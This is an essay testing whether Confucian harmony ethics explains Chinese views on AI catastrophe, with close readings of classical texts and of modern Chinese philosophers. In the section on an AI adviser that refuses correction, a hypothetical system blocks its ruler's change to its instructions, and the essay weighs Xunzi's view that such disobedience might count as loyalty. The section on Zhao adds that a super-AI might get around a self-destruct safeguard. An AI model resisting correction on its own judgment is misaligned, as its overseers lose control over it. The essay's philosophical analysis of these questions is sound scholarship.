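# Confucian Harmony Ethics as an Explanation of Chinese Views on AI Catastrophe

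## The claim that Confucian harmony makes AI seem a partner

Confucianism is a tradition of ethical and political teaching that goes back to Confucius, who lived about 2,500 years ago. One of its central ideas is harmony (*he*, 和), the ordering of different things so that they complete and correct one another. Some Chinese and foreign commentators use this idea to explain why, in their view, Chinese people worry less than Westerners that AI will end in disaster. According to this harmony explanation, a culture of harmony and relationships has taught Chinese people to see a clever machine as a partner, while Westerners see a rival.

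The claim found an audience in autumn 2026, after Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, called for the world to slow AI development. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, pointed out that American companies cannot slow down unless China goes along. This gave people a practical reason to ask why the Chinese seemed unalarmed. Chan's answer is that Chinese companies are short of computing power and think the dangerous moment is far off, and it does not involve Confucianism. But that September a Beijing AI safety consultant gave the New York Times a cultural answer, which Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* reported in Russian. *Move Like Heaven, Hold Like Earth*, by the entrepreneur Jen Zhu, describes China as pursuing an ancient harmony that now extends to "machine and humanity".

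An AI catastrophe here means harm on the scale of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over society, so deepfakes and lost jobs don't count. Chinese official documents usually use the narrower term "loss of control", which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That could lead to a catastrophe or remain a contained accident. Chan describes the route that American companies have in mind, in which they use AI systems to build better AI systems until the process moves too fast for anyone to steer. A sceptical essayist for the Social Science Research Council describes what believers expect to happen next, which is that a superintelligence outwits people by deception, force or persuasion, gathers enormous power and destroys them.

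The harmony explanation also relies on the relational view of persons, which holds that roles and relationships, such as being a daughter, teacher or neighbour, make a person who she is, rather than being added to an already independent individual. This view leads naturally to the question of what relationship people should have with machines. The Berggruen Institute's *confucian commonsense meets the ai revolution* announces a seminar in which Professor Ames drew on Confucian philosophy to rethink the robot, a word that the playwright Karel Čapek took in 1920 from a Slavonic term for forced labour.

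### Bing Song's three reasons

The fullest statement of the case is Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, which gathered Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist scholars for a series of seminars over eighteen months. Noema's *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future* introduced her essay as a report of the views she heard there. According to *Context and Inquiry*, the introduction to an English volume from the project, the organisers asked how the essence of humans, nature and machines is changing, what ethical framework (if any) should regulate relations between people and machines, what values AI should learn, and where Chinese philosophy should go next. These questions concern what philosophers think and recommend, not what other Chinese people believe.

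Song wants to explain why there has been "much less panic in China than in the West" over existential risk. She begins with the place of human beings in the universe, arguing that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism all reject anthropocentrism, the belief that people stand apart from and above nature. Confucians and Daoists both draw on the *I Ching*, or Book of Changes, which describes a trinity of heaven, earth and man. In this trinity, people have a special ability to learn from nature and help it flourish, but they act within the natural order and in awe of its laws. She cites Laozi, the founder of Daoism, who held that man takes his law from the earth, and Zhuangzi, a Daoist of the fourth century BCE, who said that the universe and man are one. Buddhists go further and teach the equality of all sentient beings.

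She draws mixed conclusions about AI from this. She first argues that because AI is not a natural development, respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it. She then gives reasons for calm. Many Chinese philosophers, she reports, are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. People have also always lived with beings more capable than themselves in some ways, and a Daoist, whose world is full of immortals, could see an AI as one more super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars, she adds, "have started thinking about" giving AI a place in the ethical order by "potentially viewing AIs as companions or friends". That tentative sentence is the essay's only support for the idea of AI as a partner. Doubt about superhuman machines could calm people anywhere, whether or not they value harmony.

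The Daoist material also gives the claim mixed support. At a 2020 workshop on Chinese classics, described in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, the philosopher Gai Fei contrasted Western stories that rank gods above humans with Chinese myths in which spirits deal with people and bless those who treat them well. On this view, a superhuman AI would look less like a competitor. But the historian Zhang Baichun told the same workshop that ancient Mohist, Daoist and Confucian scholars were apprehensive about new machines. Zhuangzi disapproved even of a device for drawing water from a well, because he thought clever devices went with scheming minds. An excerpt in Big Think from the collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025) compares such warnings to European intellectuals' unease about the technologies of their day.

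Song's next reason is that Chinese culture accepts change. The *I Ching*, as she reads it, teaches that constant change is the ultimate reality, and Confucians took from it a duty to anticipate and manage change, which she calls "humanistic dynamism". Daoists value adapting to circumstances, and Buddhists hold that the reality we perceive is impermanent. Song qualifies this reason with "perhaps", and her caution is justified because recent history would produce the same attitude. Lavender Au, a writer who lives in Beijing, argues in a Guardian essay, which a Bulgarian site summarised as *На Запад хората смятат, че AI ще унищожи света*, that people who have been through market reform, mass layoffs at state firms and a decade of bubbles find another upheaval familiar. A sixty-year-old Chinese woman has been exposed to both influences, so her composure does not show which of them produced it.

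The remaining reason is self-cultivation. Song follows the philosopher Thomé Fang in holding that all three traditions ask for self-restraint, constant introspection and an endless pursuit of sagehood. Many Chinese philosophers therefore respond to talk of existential risk by looking inward: people may be "the crux of the problem", and will not make morally sound AI until they are ethically responsible themselves. It is hard to see why this should calm anyone, since it moves the danger from the machine to its makers, and a reader with a low opinion of the makers may well end up more worried. Song still makes human self-introspection the first priority in her later lecture slides at the University of Tokyo, where she also proposes treating AI systems as *wu* (物), the classical category of things.

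### The alarm among Confucians

Before giving her reasons for calm, Song writes that many Chinese philosophers share the Western concern about human autonomy and the loss of purpose in life, and that Confucian scholars "seem to be the most alarmed". Readers who know her argument only second-hand would hardly expect this. Confucian scholars are alarmed because some developments in AI and robotics, especially in family relationships and elder care, threaten the foundation of a teaching that stresses bloodlines and familial norms.

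The relational view of persons helps to explain this. If looking after an ageing father is part of what makes someone a son, a robot that does it for him takes away part of his role as a son. So the premise that is meant to make AI a partner also supports the complaint that the machine is taking a person's place. Bella Pei Wang (2026) makes a related case in *Best Friend or Cybermother?*, a talk for Duke University, using Confucian ethics to dispute the industry's claim that AI companions are a remedy for loneliness. A scholar can dread robot nurses without fearing extinction from superintelligence, and Song's remarks are consistent if that is what she found. But in that case, being Confucian is a poor predictor of being relaxed about AI.

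The argument about humanity's place in the universe may also not be very Confucian. The immortals are Daoist, and the equality of sentient beings is Buddhist. The Berggruen Institute's press release for the project's Chinese book lists a chapter on AI and Taoist religion and another on whether machines can flow like the *dao*. Some scholars of Confucius, meanwhile, give humans a central place. Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026) covers a September forum where Dimitra Amarantidou, of Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, said that Confucius's focus on *ren* (仁), or humaneness, helps us "keep the humans at the center". She also said that "Confucius cannot answer the question of how to regulate AI agents who turn rogue."

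### How the press simplifies it

In Asia Times, Jan Krikke makes in about a paragraph the argument that Song develops over an essay. In his account, Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas led Chinese thinkers long ago to see intelligence as part of nature and not as humanity's rival. To his credit, he names all three traditions. His next paragraph begins, "The Chinese state thus treats AI as an instrument of harmony and efficiency". That "thus" is his only link between ancient philosophy and current policy, and he cites no official or document to support it. His account also leaves out Song's "perhaps" and "probably", the alarmed Confucians, the philosophers who doubt that machines will surpass us, and the suggestion that respect for nature might mean suppressing AI.

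Krikke also offers a different cause, apparently without noticing. He says Chinese calm reflects trust in the social system's ability to coordinate, and confidence that the institutions that steered industrialisation can manage AI as well. People could have that trust without having read the Confucian classics, and could lose it after one bad accident. He also says that Chinese discourse treats AI primarily as a tool. If people are calm because they see AI as a tool rather than a partner, the harmony explanation correctly predicts their calm but gives the wrong reason for it.

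Other popular versions differ on what the tradition contributes. Zhu builds hers from the *I Ching*, Laozi and Zhuangzi and never names Confucius, though she is confident that the people who lead China's frontier technologies absorbed this outlook as children. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, argues that Westerners define themselves by intelligence and so feel threatened by an intelligent machine, whereas Confucians define a human being by *ren* (humaneness), which machine intelligence doesn't threaten. This argument is neater than the one about partnership, and it doesn't depend on seeing AI as a friend. However, it gives no protection against a system that is both inhumane and powerful, and Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher Bertrand mainly relies on, warns that making AI share our values could be suicidal. Lo (2026), in *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*,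 uses "Confucian" to mean the social responsibility that Chinese officials and bosses show towards citizens and workers.

### Four links

Spelled out, the harmony explanation is a chain of four claims:

1. Confucian thought centres on harmony and on relationships.
2. This thought implies that AI is, or can be, a partner or companion.
3. Chinese people, AI developers and officials hold that view of AI, and hold it because of the tradition.
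4. Holding it makes them worry less about an AI catastrophe.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A philosophy of relationships may not cover machines, or may rank them too low for friendship. Philosophers may develop a doctrine of companionship with machines that no engineer has heard of. And someone may think of AI as a companion and still fear it, as people fear what a relative might do.

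Song's essay bears on the first two claims, and on the last she offers an expert's guess about why philosophers are calm. She offers almost no evidence on the third, and what she does offer points the other way, since she concedes that a human-centred mindset is "still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China". The Berggruen Institute similarly admits in its account of its workshop that Chinese attitudes to AI often seem to mirror the Western picture of master and slave. The third claim also combines two claims that are easily confused, that people see AI as a partner and that Confucian harmony is the reason. A commuter who chats with an app every evening may call it a friend because it answers kindly at midnight, without any Confucian influence.

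### Description, proposal and official framing

Part of the confusion arises because writers use the word "harmony" for different purposes. A writer may be reporting that Chinese people see AI as a partner, or urging readers to see it that way. She may also be writing for a state or institution that has chosen the word to present its policy, whether or not the drafters believe it. Song moves from description to proposal within a few pages. She starts by explaining why there is less panic, and ends by declaring it time to replace zero-sum competition and unbridled individualism. Passages that urge a change of attitude are weak evidence that Chinese people already see AI as a partner, and may even be evidence against it, because writers do not usually urge a view on people who already hold it.

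Finding out whether the claim describes what people in China think would require asking people outside philosophy departments, ideally without mentioning harmony first. If the tradition is the cause, people in China who are more attached to Confucian values should be more likely to see AI as a partner and, for that reason, less worried. Other places with a long history of Confucian education, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, should lean the same way, after allowing for their many other differences. High optimism scores would not settle the question, because optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside" in a population that remembers the layoffs of the 1990s, as Qian (2026) argues in *Boarding China's Last Bus*.

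Official wording on AI may shift with the occasion, and it may not match the government's rules. A forum report by Xinhua, the state news agency, at the end of September 2026 set Confucian thought beside AI governance and quoted an Argentine scholar who linked the Belt and Road Initiative to Confucianism. Earlier that month, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) attributed the optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change, and did not mention Confucius. The state-run Global Times' *Beyond 'accustomed to change'*, a reply to a Guardian article, credits years of paying by phone and shopping online. The government may still value harmony, but it does not treat AI as a friend in its rules. Chan notes that most new public-facing models in China must pass a battery of government tests before release, and that the state restricts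 how humanlike a chatbot may be.

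## What classical Confucian texts say about harmony and non-human things

The harmony explanation begins with two claims: that Confucian thought centres on harmony and relationships, and that this thought makes, or could make, AI a partner. Readers can check both against the Confucian classics, a set of thirteen ancient texts, none of which Confucius wrote himself, and against the work of later thinkers who built on them. These texts discuss ministers, oxen, a burning stable and broken roof tiles, but not AI, so anything a modern writer concludes about AI from them is an extrapolation.

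### Harmony and sameness

Chinese thinkers had developed an idea of harmony before Confucius was born. Near the end of the Western Zhou dynasty (1046–771 BCE), a court official named Shi Bo explained to a nobleman why the dynasty was heading for ruin. In his speech, which survives in the *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches from the ancient states, he complained that the king had abandoned harmony for sameness (*tong*, 同). Harmony produces things, he said, whereas sameness cannot continue. He meant this almost physically, in that different things grow when someone combines them, while adding more of the same only uses it up. He gave the examples that a single note does not make music and a single flavour does not make a meal. *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025), a short gloss on the saying in China Youth Daily, takes its political lesson to be that rulers should preserve what is distinctive in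 different people and things.

The best-known account comes from the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle of the following centuries. In 522 BCE the Duke of Qi, back from a hunt, remarked that only his favourite, Ju, was in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replied that Ju was merely the same as him. Yan Ying said harmony was like making a stew, for which a cook needs water, fire, vinegar, salt and plums, and adds what is lacking and reduces what is too strong. In the same way, a minister should point out any flaw in a plan the ruler approves and any merit in a plan he rejects. Ju just said yes when the duke said yes, which Yan Ying compared to seasoning water with water, a dish nobody would eat. Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013), a teacher's blog post, has the whole exchange in Chinese and English.

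Confucius, who was about thirty at the time, adopted the contrast. In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, he says that the *junzi* (君子), or morally refined person, harmonises with others without being the same as them, while the petty person does the reverse (13.23). He also warns that a ruler whose only pleasure is that nobody contradicts him may ruin his state if what he says is wrong (13.15).

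Chenyang Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) interprets harmony in such passages as an activity, sustained by tension between parties that remain different. Li finds no fixed order in the Confucian universe, so people have to create harmony by conscious effort. Each party limits the others and gives them room to grow, and Li concludes that monopoly and hegemony are contrary to the spirit of harmony. He also cites Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, who said that harmonising with others by wickedness is mere fawning. Wong's *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* (2025) likewise finds room for disagreement and contest in the early Confucian ideal, and his *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) treats conflict between harmony and the freedom to think differently as a constant possibility.

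None of this is a reason to be calm about a powerful newcomer. The Han dynasty thinker Dong Zhongshu comes closer to giving one. He believed that harmony and disharmony alternate in the workings of heaven and earth and that disharmony finally turns into harmony. But that harmony could return after a dynasty or a species has been lost. Confucius also said that a humane person has no anxiety, but this is not a general argument against worry. Li explains that the humane are at ease because they have nothing to hide and do not fret about their own gains. They still worry about the moral state of society, as Confucius evidently did.

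Scholars disagree about how central harmony is to Confucianism. Li calls it the highest principle of the Confucian universe, though he concedes that neither the *Analects* nor the *Mencius* says much about it. Leung, in *Harmony as a Manifestation of the Central Confucian Concept of Benevolence*, objects that benevolence (*ren*) is and should be the central ideal. On Leung's view, a Confucian would ask whether an intelligent machine was humane before asking whether it could fit in. The first link is therefore sound if it means that harmony is a major Confucian ideal, but much weaker if harmony means getting along, which is closer to what Yan Ying called sameness. Li adds that Chinese rulers, ancient and modern, have suppressed individuals in the name of harmony.

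### Kin, people and things

Confucian ethics has a place for non-human things (*wu*, 物). Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, says in 7A45 of his book that a *junzi* is affectionate to his kin, humane to people in general, and caring towards things. He uses a different verb for each, and he says explicitly that the *junzi* does not extend humaneness to things or family affection to people in general. Confucians defended this graded love against the followers of Mozi, who taught equal care for everyone and whom Mencius accused of denying their own fathers.

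The verb for things, *ai* (愛), now means "love", which makes the passage sound warmer than it is. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries imperial examination candidates had to study for centuries, explained that "things" here are birds, beasts, grasses and trees, and that caring for them means taking them in season and using them with restraint. Mencius tells a story consistent with this, in which a king took pity on a trembling ox on its way to sacrifice and had a sheep killed instead. Mencius took the king's pity as a sign that he could become a good ruler, then asked why his kindness had reached an animal but not yet his people. AI could have a place among things, and Li has since proposed one. But things are the lowest of the three grades, and people owe them careful use.

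Zhang Zai (1020–1077) comes closer to supporting the harmony explanation. He opens his "Western Inscription" by calling heaven his father and earth his mother, which makes all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. If AI counts as a thing, it is a companion too, so the passage offers strong classical support for seeing AI as a partner. But Zhang ranks the members of this family, with the ruler as the eldest son and the great ministers as his stewards. Some of his contemporaries worried that he had slipped into Mozi's equal care. When Yang Shi raised this with his teacher Cheng Yi, Cheng replied that principle is one but each thing's share in it differs. Zhu Xi admired the text but noted that things are not of our kind and are not as noble as people.

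Zhang also used the phrase "the unity of heaven and humanity" (*tian ren he yi*, 天人合一), which has since become a slogan for the whole outlook. It means that humans belong to one order with nature and the cosmos. *The Ecological Turn in New Confucian Humanism* (Tu, 2001) quotes an older basis for the idea in the *Doctrine of the Mean*. According to that passage, only the most sincere people can fully realise their own nature. They can then realise the nature of other people, then that of things, and finally help heaven and earth in their work and form a trinity with them. Unity in this sense is a difficult human achievement that animals such as oxen do not reach.

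Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Ming dynasty official and philosopher, extended the idea as far as stones. His argument, which appears in English in *Selections from the Writings of Wang Yangming*, is a series of cases, each answering an objection to the one before:

1. Anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and commiseration, which shows that his humanity forms one body with the child. But the child is of his own species.
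2. He also cannot bear the cries of birds and animals about to die. But they have feelings, as he does.
3. He pities plants when he sees them broken. But plants are alive, as he is.
4. Even shattered tiles and stones cause him some regret, and they are neither alive nor sentient.

If a roof tile is part of this body, an AI system would easily qualify too. But the feeling weakens from alarm to regret as Wang goes down the list, and Tu concludes that forming one body means a highly differentiated connection with things, not a romantic union. A student asked Wang why the classics tell us to treat some things better than others if everything is one body. Wang answered that a body is one, yet the hands and feet protect the head. He said that we care about both plants and animals, yet can bear to feed the plants to the animals, and that we care about both animals and people, yet can bear to slaughter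 animals to feed our parents. If there is only enough food to save a parent or a stranger, he said, we save the parent. *Confucian Environmental Virtue Ethics* also concludes from Wang that a virtuous person feels one body with all things but still makes distinctions in caring for them.

A Confucian who followed Wang would therefore be sorry to see an AI system smashed. That is a long way from trusting it.

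### People before horses

Other passages put people first more directly. *Analects* 10 records that a stable burned down while Confucius was at court. When he came back, he asked whether anyone was hurt but did not ask about the horses. Zhu Xi commented that Confucius did care about the horses but was too worried about people to ask about them, and that it is right to value people above livestock. The story bothered some readers. Classical Chinese has no punctuation, and an old alternative reading moves the pause by one word, so that Confucius first asks whether or not anyone was hurt and then asks about the horses.

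Mencius says in 4B19 that the difference between people and animals is slight, and that ordinary people lose it while the *junzi* keeps it. The difference is moral. People have the beginnings of compassion, shame, courtesy and a sense of right and wrong, and he says that anyone without these is not human. By this standard, a machine more intelligent than any person would still not be equal to a human if it lacked compassion. It might be dangerous, though, and Mencius gives no reason to think that a creature without compassion would treat people well.

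The clearest ranking is in Xunzi's chapter on the regulations of a king. Water and fire have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, animals have awareness but no sense of what is right, and people have all four, which makes them the noblest beings under heaven. A language model does not fit neatly into this ranking, since it is not alive but can produce arguments about what is right. Xunzi then explains that people, though weaker than oxen and slower than horses, can use both because people can form communities. They can do this because they divide up roles, and the division holds because they have a sense of what is right.

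Xunzi bases human supremacy on people's ability to organise themselves. He does not say what would happen if some other kind of being became better at this than people are, but his reasoning would give little support to human supremacy if one did. He also did not think that heaven would look after people. In his chapter on heaven, he tells his readers to understand the division between heaven's work and humanity's, and asks whether it would not be better to master and use what heaven provides than to sing its praises. Anyone who calls the unity of heaven and humanity *the* Confucian view has to leave out Xunzi, or at least read him very selectively.

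### Is Confucianism human-centred?

Modern scholars disagree about these passages, partly because "human-centred" can mean either that people stand apart from nature or that they rank highest within it. Nearly every Confucian text rejects the first idea, and quite a few accept the second.

Tu is mainly concerned with people's alienation from nature, which he attributes to anthropocentrism. He calls the Confucian view "anthropocosmic" by contrast, meaning that it embeds human beings in the cosmic order. Guo goes further towards equality, arguing in *WANG Yang-ming's Life Concern and Ecological Wisdom* that for Wang Yangming mountains, animals, trees and even stones have their own spirit and value. Wang did write that plants, tiles and stones share in innate moral knowledge. But he explained this by saying that the innate knowledge of human beings *is* that of the plants and stones, and that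 without it they could not be what they are. This could be read as raising the status of stones or as making them depend on us. The *Book of Rites*, one of the thirteen classics, similarly calls human beings the heart of heaven and earth, which makes them part of nature but also its most important part.

The human-centred reading has been common enough to affect what scholars study. Wee (2009), in *Mencius and the Natural Environment*, observes that environmental ethicists who look to East Asia usually turn to Taoism and Buddhism. The few who consider Confucianism pay almost no attention to its earliest thinkers, most likely because they see these thinkers as humanists interested in how people should treat one another.

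Song argues that a non-anthropocentric culture accepts superhuman machines calmly. That argument requires more than rejecting the separation between humans and nature, because people who believe they belong to nature may also believe they are the best thing in it, and a superior machine would threaten that status.

Tu's history also raises doubts about whether these ideas reached ordinary people. For more than a century, Tu writes, Chinese intellectuals regarded the unity of heaven and humanity as an archaic irrelevance, while modernisation was China's most powerful ideology. He credits the idea's revival late in the twentieth century to three elderly philosophers: Qian Mu in Taiwan, Tang Junyi in Hong Kong and Feng Youlan in Beijing. Qian's wife and students wondered what was new about such an old idea. Feng had earlier embraced the Marxist notion of struggle, and Tu sees his return to harmony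 as an implicit criticism of Mao's belief that people could conquer nature. Tu may exaggerate the neglect to make the revival look braver. But if he is even roughly right, it is odd to treat the idea as an unbroken habit of mind that now determines how Chinese people feel about AI.

### What Confucians share with Daoists and Buddhists

Several ideas that writers on AI call Confucian are not exclusively Confucian. Shi Bo and Yan Ying, for example, used the idea of harmony before there were any Confucians. Li reports that Daoists accused Confucians of trying too hard to create harmony when they should have let things take their natural course. A commentator who says that Chinese people will adapt to AI by going with the flow is therefore taking the Daoist side of this argument, since the Confucian side calls for intervention.

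Daoism and Buddhism also share the idea of oneness with all things. When asked where the Way was, the Daoist Zhuangzi named ants and tiles, among other things. In the eighth century the Buddhist monk Zhanran argued that even insentient things have Buddha-nature. Both men lived before Wang Yangming, who also wrote about tiles. Shun (1998), in *Wang Yangming (1472–1529)*, notes that Wang at times used ideas and metaphors from Daoism and Chan (Zen) Buddhism, while criticising both schools for neglecting family ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, he had come to see them as socially irresponsible. Guo, however, traces Wang's concern for living things to Confucius, Mencius and the eleventh-century Confucian Cheng Hao. Both accounts could be true, since Cheng Hao had also studied Daoism and Buddhism.

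Like Bing Song, the philosopher Bin Song argues from all three traditions at once. According to Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024), he thinks their holistic view of the world can accommodate AI better than Western traditions can. That may be true of the three taken together, but Xunzi complained that Zhuangzi was so blinded by heaven that he did not understand human beings. Confucians insisted, against their rivals, that people have particular duties to particular people, and that family comes before strangers and people before things. So the most distinctively Confucian ideas give the least support for seeing AI as a companion.

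### An adviser that refuses correction

To see what these ideas imply, suppose a ruler installs an AI system as his adviser, and for ten years it predicts floods, harvests and revenues better than any minister. The ruler then decides that it is favouring the cities over the countryside and orders his engineers to change its instructions. The system concludes that he is mistaken and blocks the change, so he has lost control of it, at least for now.

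During the ten good years, a Confucian who remembered Yan Ying would have had reason to welcome the system because it pointed out flaws in the ruler's plans, as a good minister should. He would have feared a machine that, like Ju, agreed with whatever its user said. But he might have become uneasy about the system even before anything went wrong. If the human ministers stopped offering opinions because the system was usually right, the court would have only one source of advice. Yan Ying's complaint about seasoning water with water would then apply, even if the advice was excellent.

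The refusal breaks the arrangement altogether. Yan Ying's minister *presents* (*xian*, 獻, a verb for offering something to a superior) what the ruler has overlooked, and the ruler still decides. Yan Ying's cook also reduces whatever is too strong, so somebody must be able to weaken the strongest flavour. An admirer of the system could reply that it has become the cook and balances everyone's interests better than a human could, and Yan Ying doesn't say who would be the cook at court. But on Li's account of harmony, each party has to limit the others, and nobody can limit this system.

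Role duties give a more exact answer, because Confucians thought hard about disobedient ministers. Ruler and minister form one of the five basic relationships, along with father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friends. Each side has duties, and the minister's duty is not simply to obey. Just before the soup speech, the *Zuozhuan* tells of a gamekeeper who ignored the duke's summons (Frog in a Well prints the Chinese text). The duke had summoned him with a bow, the signal for a lower officer, instead of the leather cap used for gamekeepers. The duke let him go, and Confucius approved of his keeping to his office. Xunzi goes much further, calling it loyalty to disobey an order when doing so benefits the ruler and usurpation when it doesn't. He even praises a nobleman who took command of his king's army without permission and saved the state.

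This is the best argument for the AI adviser, which Xunzi might call loyal if it is right about the countryside. Mencius adds a condition. The ancient minister Yi Yin had banished a young king who was governing badly, and a student asked whether any worthy minister could do the same. Mencius answered that he could if he had Yi Yin's intentions, and that otherwise it would be usurpation. Yi Yin gave the throne back after three years, once the king had reformed. The ruler in this case has no such evidence about his adviser, because he cannot see its intentions and it refuses to give control back. Mencius also told a king that ministers of royal blood may depose a ruler who ignores repeated warnings, while ministers from other families should resign. An AI adviser would belong to the second group, and the closest it could come to resigning is letting people switch it off.

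An AI may not be a minister at all. In *Analects* 2.12 Confucius says that a *junzi* is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use. Seok explains that many Confucian scholars therefore find the idea of a Confucian AI contradictory, because a program has no character to cultivate. He thinks, however, that designers could train a system to recognise particular roles and duties. If the sceptics are right, the ruler has a malfunctioning tool, and the latitude that Mencius allowed the minister Yi Yin does not apply to it.

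The ruler's duties under graded love depend on what the AI adviser is. If it is a thing, he owes it careful use and perhaps some regret when he dismantles it, but he owes far more to the farmers who depend on its forecasts. He would still owe the farmers more if he treated it as a colleague. The more worrying question is how the adviser would rank the ruler. A system with graded loves of its own might care most for other systems and treat people the way Mencius thought people should treat oxen, using them with restraint. That restraint might not protect them, since the king in Mencius's story who pitied an ox had a sheep killed in its place.

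A more optimistic Confucian would object that the story assumes the worst by having the system refuse correction. Seok cites the ethicists Kim and Strudler, who would rather give robots role obligations than rights because they think rights set people and machines against each other while roles encourage teamwork. A machine that had learned its role properly might accept correction as a good minister does. But whether it would is an engineering question that neither Yan Ying nor Mencius can help answer. Scholars who agreed on the meaning of every passage could still disagree about how the machine would behave.

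## How Chinese philosophers apply Confucian ethics to AI

The Confucian classics leave open whether an AI system is a thing, a minister or something that Confucians have no name for. The best-known modern attempt to answer this question began in late 2017, when the Berggruen Institute started holding workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists. The resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, came out in Chinese in 2020 and partly in English in 2021. Its press release names seventeen contributors, seven of whom were past or present fellows of the institute.

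The organisers did not ask the contributors how likely a catastrophe is or how much anyone worries about one. The contributors also wrote before ChatGPT existed, so they had Go programs, care robots and science fiction in mind.

### Chenyang Li and the promotion of things

Chenyang Li, a scholar of harmony, uses "the end of humanity" to mean that people will lose the belief that they are special, not that they will die out. That belief has been weakening since Copernicus argued that the earth is not the centre of the universe and Darwin placed humans among the other evolved species. Intelligence was the last thing that set humans apart, and machines now threaten that too.

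Li thinks the Confucian distinctions will also fail to separate people from AI. Mencius said that people differ from animals because they cannot bear to see suffering, and Li replies that engineers can program a medical robot to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi said that people are supreme because they form communities, and Li replies that combat robots can coordinate as well. Li's reply to Xunzi is good, but his reply to Mencius is weaker because Mencius was talking about a feeling, and a robot that halts when a sensor registers pain may feel nothing.

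Li bases his case for giving AI moral standing on graded love. An AI system begins as a thing (*wu*), which people should value and use with restraint. But some systems will make decisions with moral consequences, such as a driverless car that must hit either a child or a grandmother. Li concludes that these systems are moral agents to some degree, which makes them candidates for the humaneness that Mencius reserved for people, though not our full equals. He believes Confucians can accept this unequal status more easily than Kantians can, because Confucians have always allowed that some people are more morally refined than others. Kantians base morality on reason, so he thinks they would have to treat an AI either as an equal or as outside morality altogether.

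The step from making decisions that matter morally to being a moral agent is doubtful. The timer on a traffic light affects which ambulance gets through, but nobody thinks it deserves humane treatment. Li would say that advanced systems differ from timers because they gather information, compare options and predict consequences. Other Confucians do not think this is enough. *Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles*, which also starts from Confucian ethics, concludes that algorithms can never replace a human moral agent and recommends keeping driverless vehicles on closed roads built for them.

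Li also considers how to make AI behave well, and he finds two methods in the tradition:

- **The Mencian method** gives the machine something like a kind heart. In practice this is a rule against hurting anyone that overrides every other instruction, which Li thinks would suit robots that care for patients.
- **The Xunzian method** gives the machine social rules, much as driverless cars obey traffic rules. The machine then pursues whatever goal its owner sets, with no overriding duty to protect people.

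The second method is clearly more dangerous, and Li combines the two by putting the benefit of humanity first and deriving the rules from it. An AI may benefit itself, but only within those limits. Even Li, the contributor most willing to raise AI's status, wants AI to exist mainly for the good of humans.

In the introduction to the English edition, Song writes that Li views AI as a "companion", though Li argues mainly from the duty to value things and use them prudently. Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in the Chinese edition is closer to the harmony explanation. Its Chinese title repeats Zhang Zai's line that things are his companions, but replaces "things" with "artificial intelligence". According to an excerpt in Big Think, both Li and Yao place AI among the creatures with which people have friendly and mutually beneficial relationships. The second link in the harmony explanation, that Confucian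 thought can make AI a companion, therefore has support among Confucian philosophers.

Li describes an undeclared arms race in robot soldiers and says that the ethics of AI could determine humanity's fate. But he assumes that an ethical code will stay in place once engineers have installed it.

### Tingyang Zhao's case for a ban

Tingyang Zhao, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that a sufficiently advanced AI would simply delete the code. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English readers to an earlier essay by Zhao on the risks of superintelligence. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did the most to popularize the subject.

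In *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Zhao argues that a machine becomes dangerous only when it is aware of itself and has free will, because it will then have interests of its own. Machines have always been better than people at what they are built for, he says, and a program that beats everyone at Go threatens nobody. He doubts that an ordinary computer can become self-aware unaided, because he thinks no algorithm, however powerful, can change the rules it runs on. Scientists would have to build in the ability to reflect on itself.

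Zhao argues that teaching a super-AI human values would not make it safe, for three reasons. People disagree about values, so a machine that learned one set would be hostile to anyone who held another. People have always fought over values and emotions, so a machine that had them would add to the fighting. And a moral code that benefited only humans would be useless to the machine, which would regard it as a virus. Zhao would rather that a super-AI had no desires or emotions. He recalls the Monkey King in the classic novel *Journey to the West*, an indestructible rebel who remained a threat to the gods, even when imprisoned under a mountain, until he became a Buddha.

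He draws his limit on technology from the *I Ching*, which contains the idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the continued flourishing of life. People invented farming, clothing and medicine to make their future more secure, he says, and no invention may put the survival of the species at stake. He then lists what it would take for people to live safely beside a super-AI:

1. Both sides would need almost unlimited energy, so that they did not compete for it.
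2. The AI would need a built-in program that destroyed it if it tried to change its own instructions or remove that program.
3. People would have to allow for this safeguard failing. The AI might find a way around it, or might set it off deliberately after people had come to depend on the AI for survival.
4. Since no safeguard is certain, the only sure method is to prohibit any all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

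Zhao admits that the self-destruct program is a philosopher's fantasy. His account of what computers cannot do is also out of date. He wrote that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever, but a chatbot today will explain that there isn't one. This makes it harder to rely on his assurance that the dangerous step needs deliberate design, though it does not show that chatbots are self-aware. If that step can happen without deliberate design, his case for a ban is stronger.

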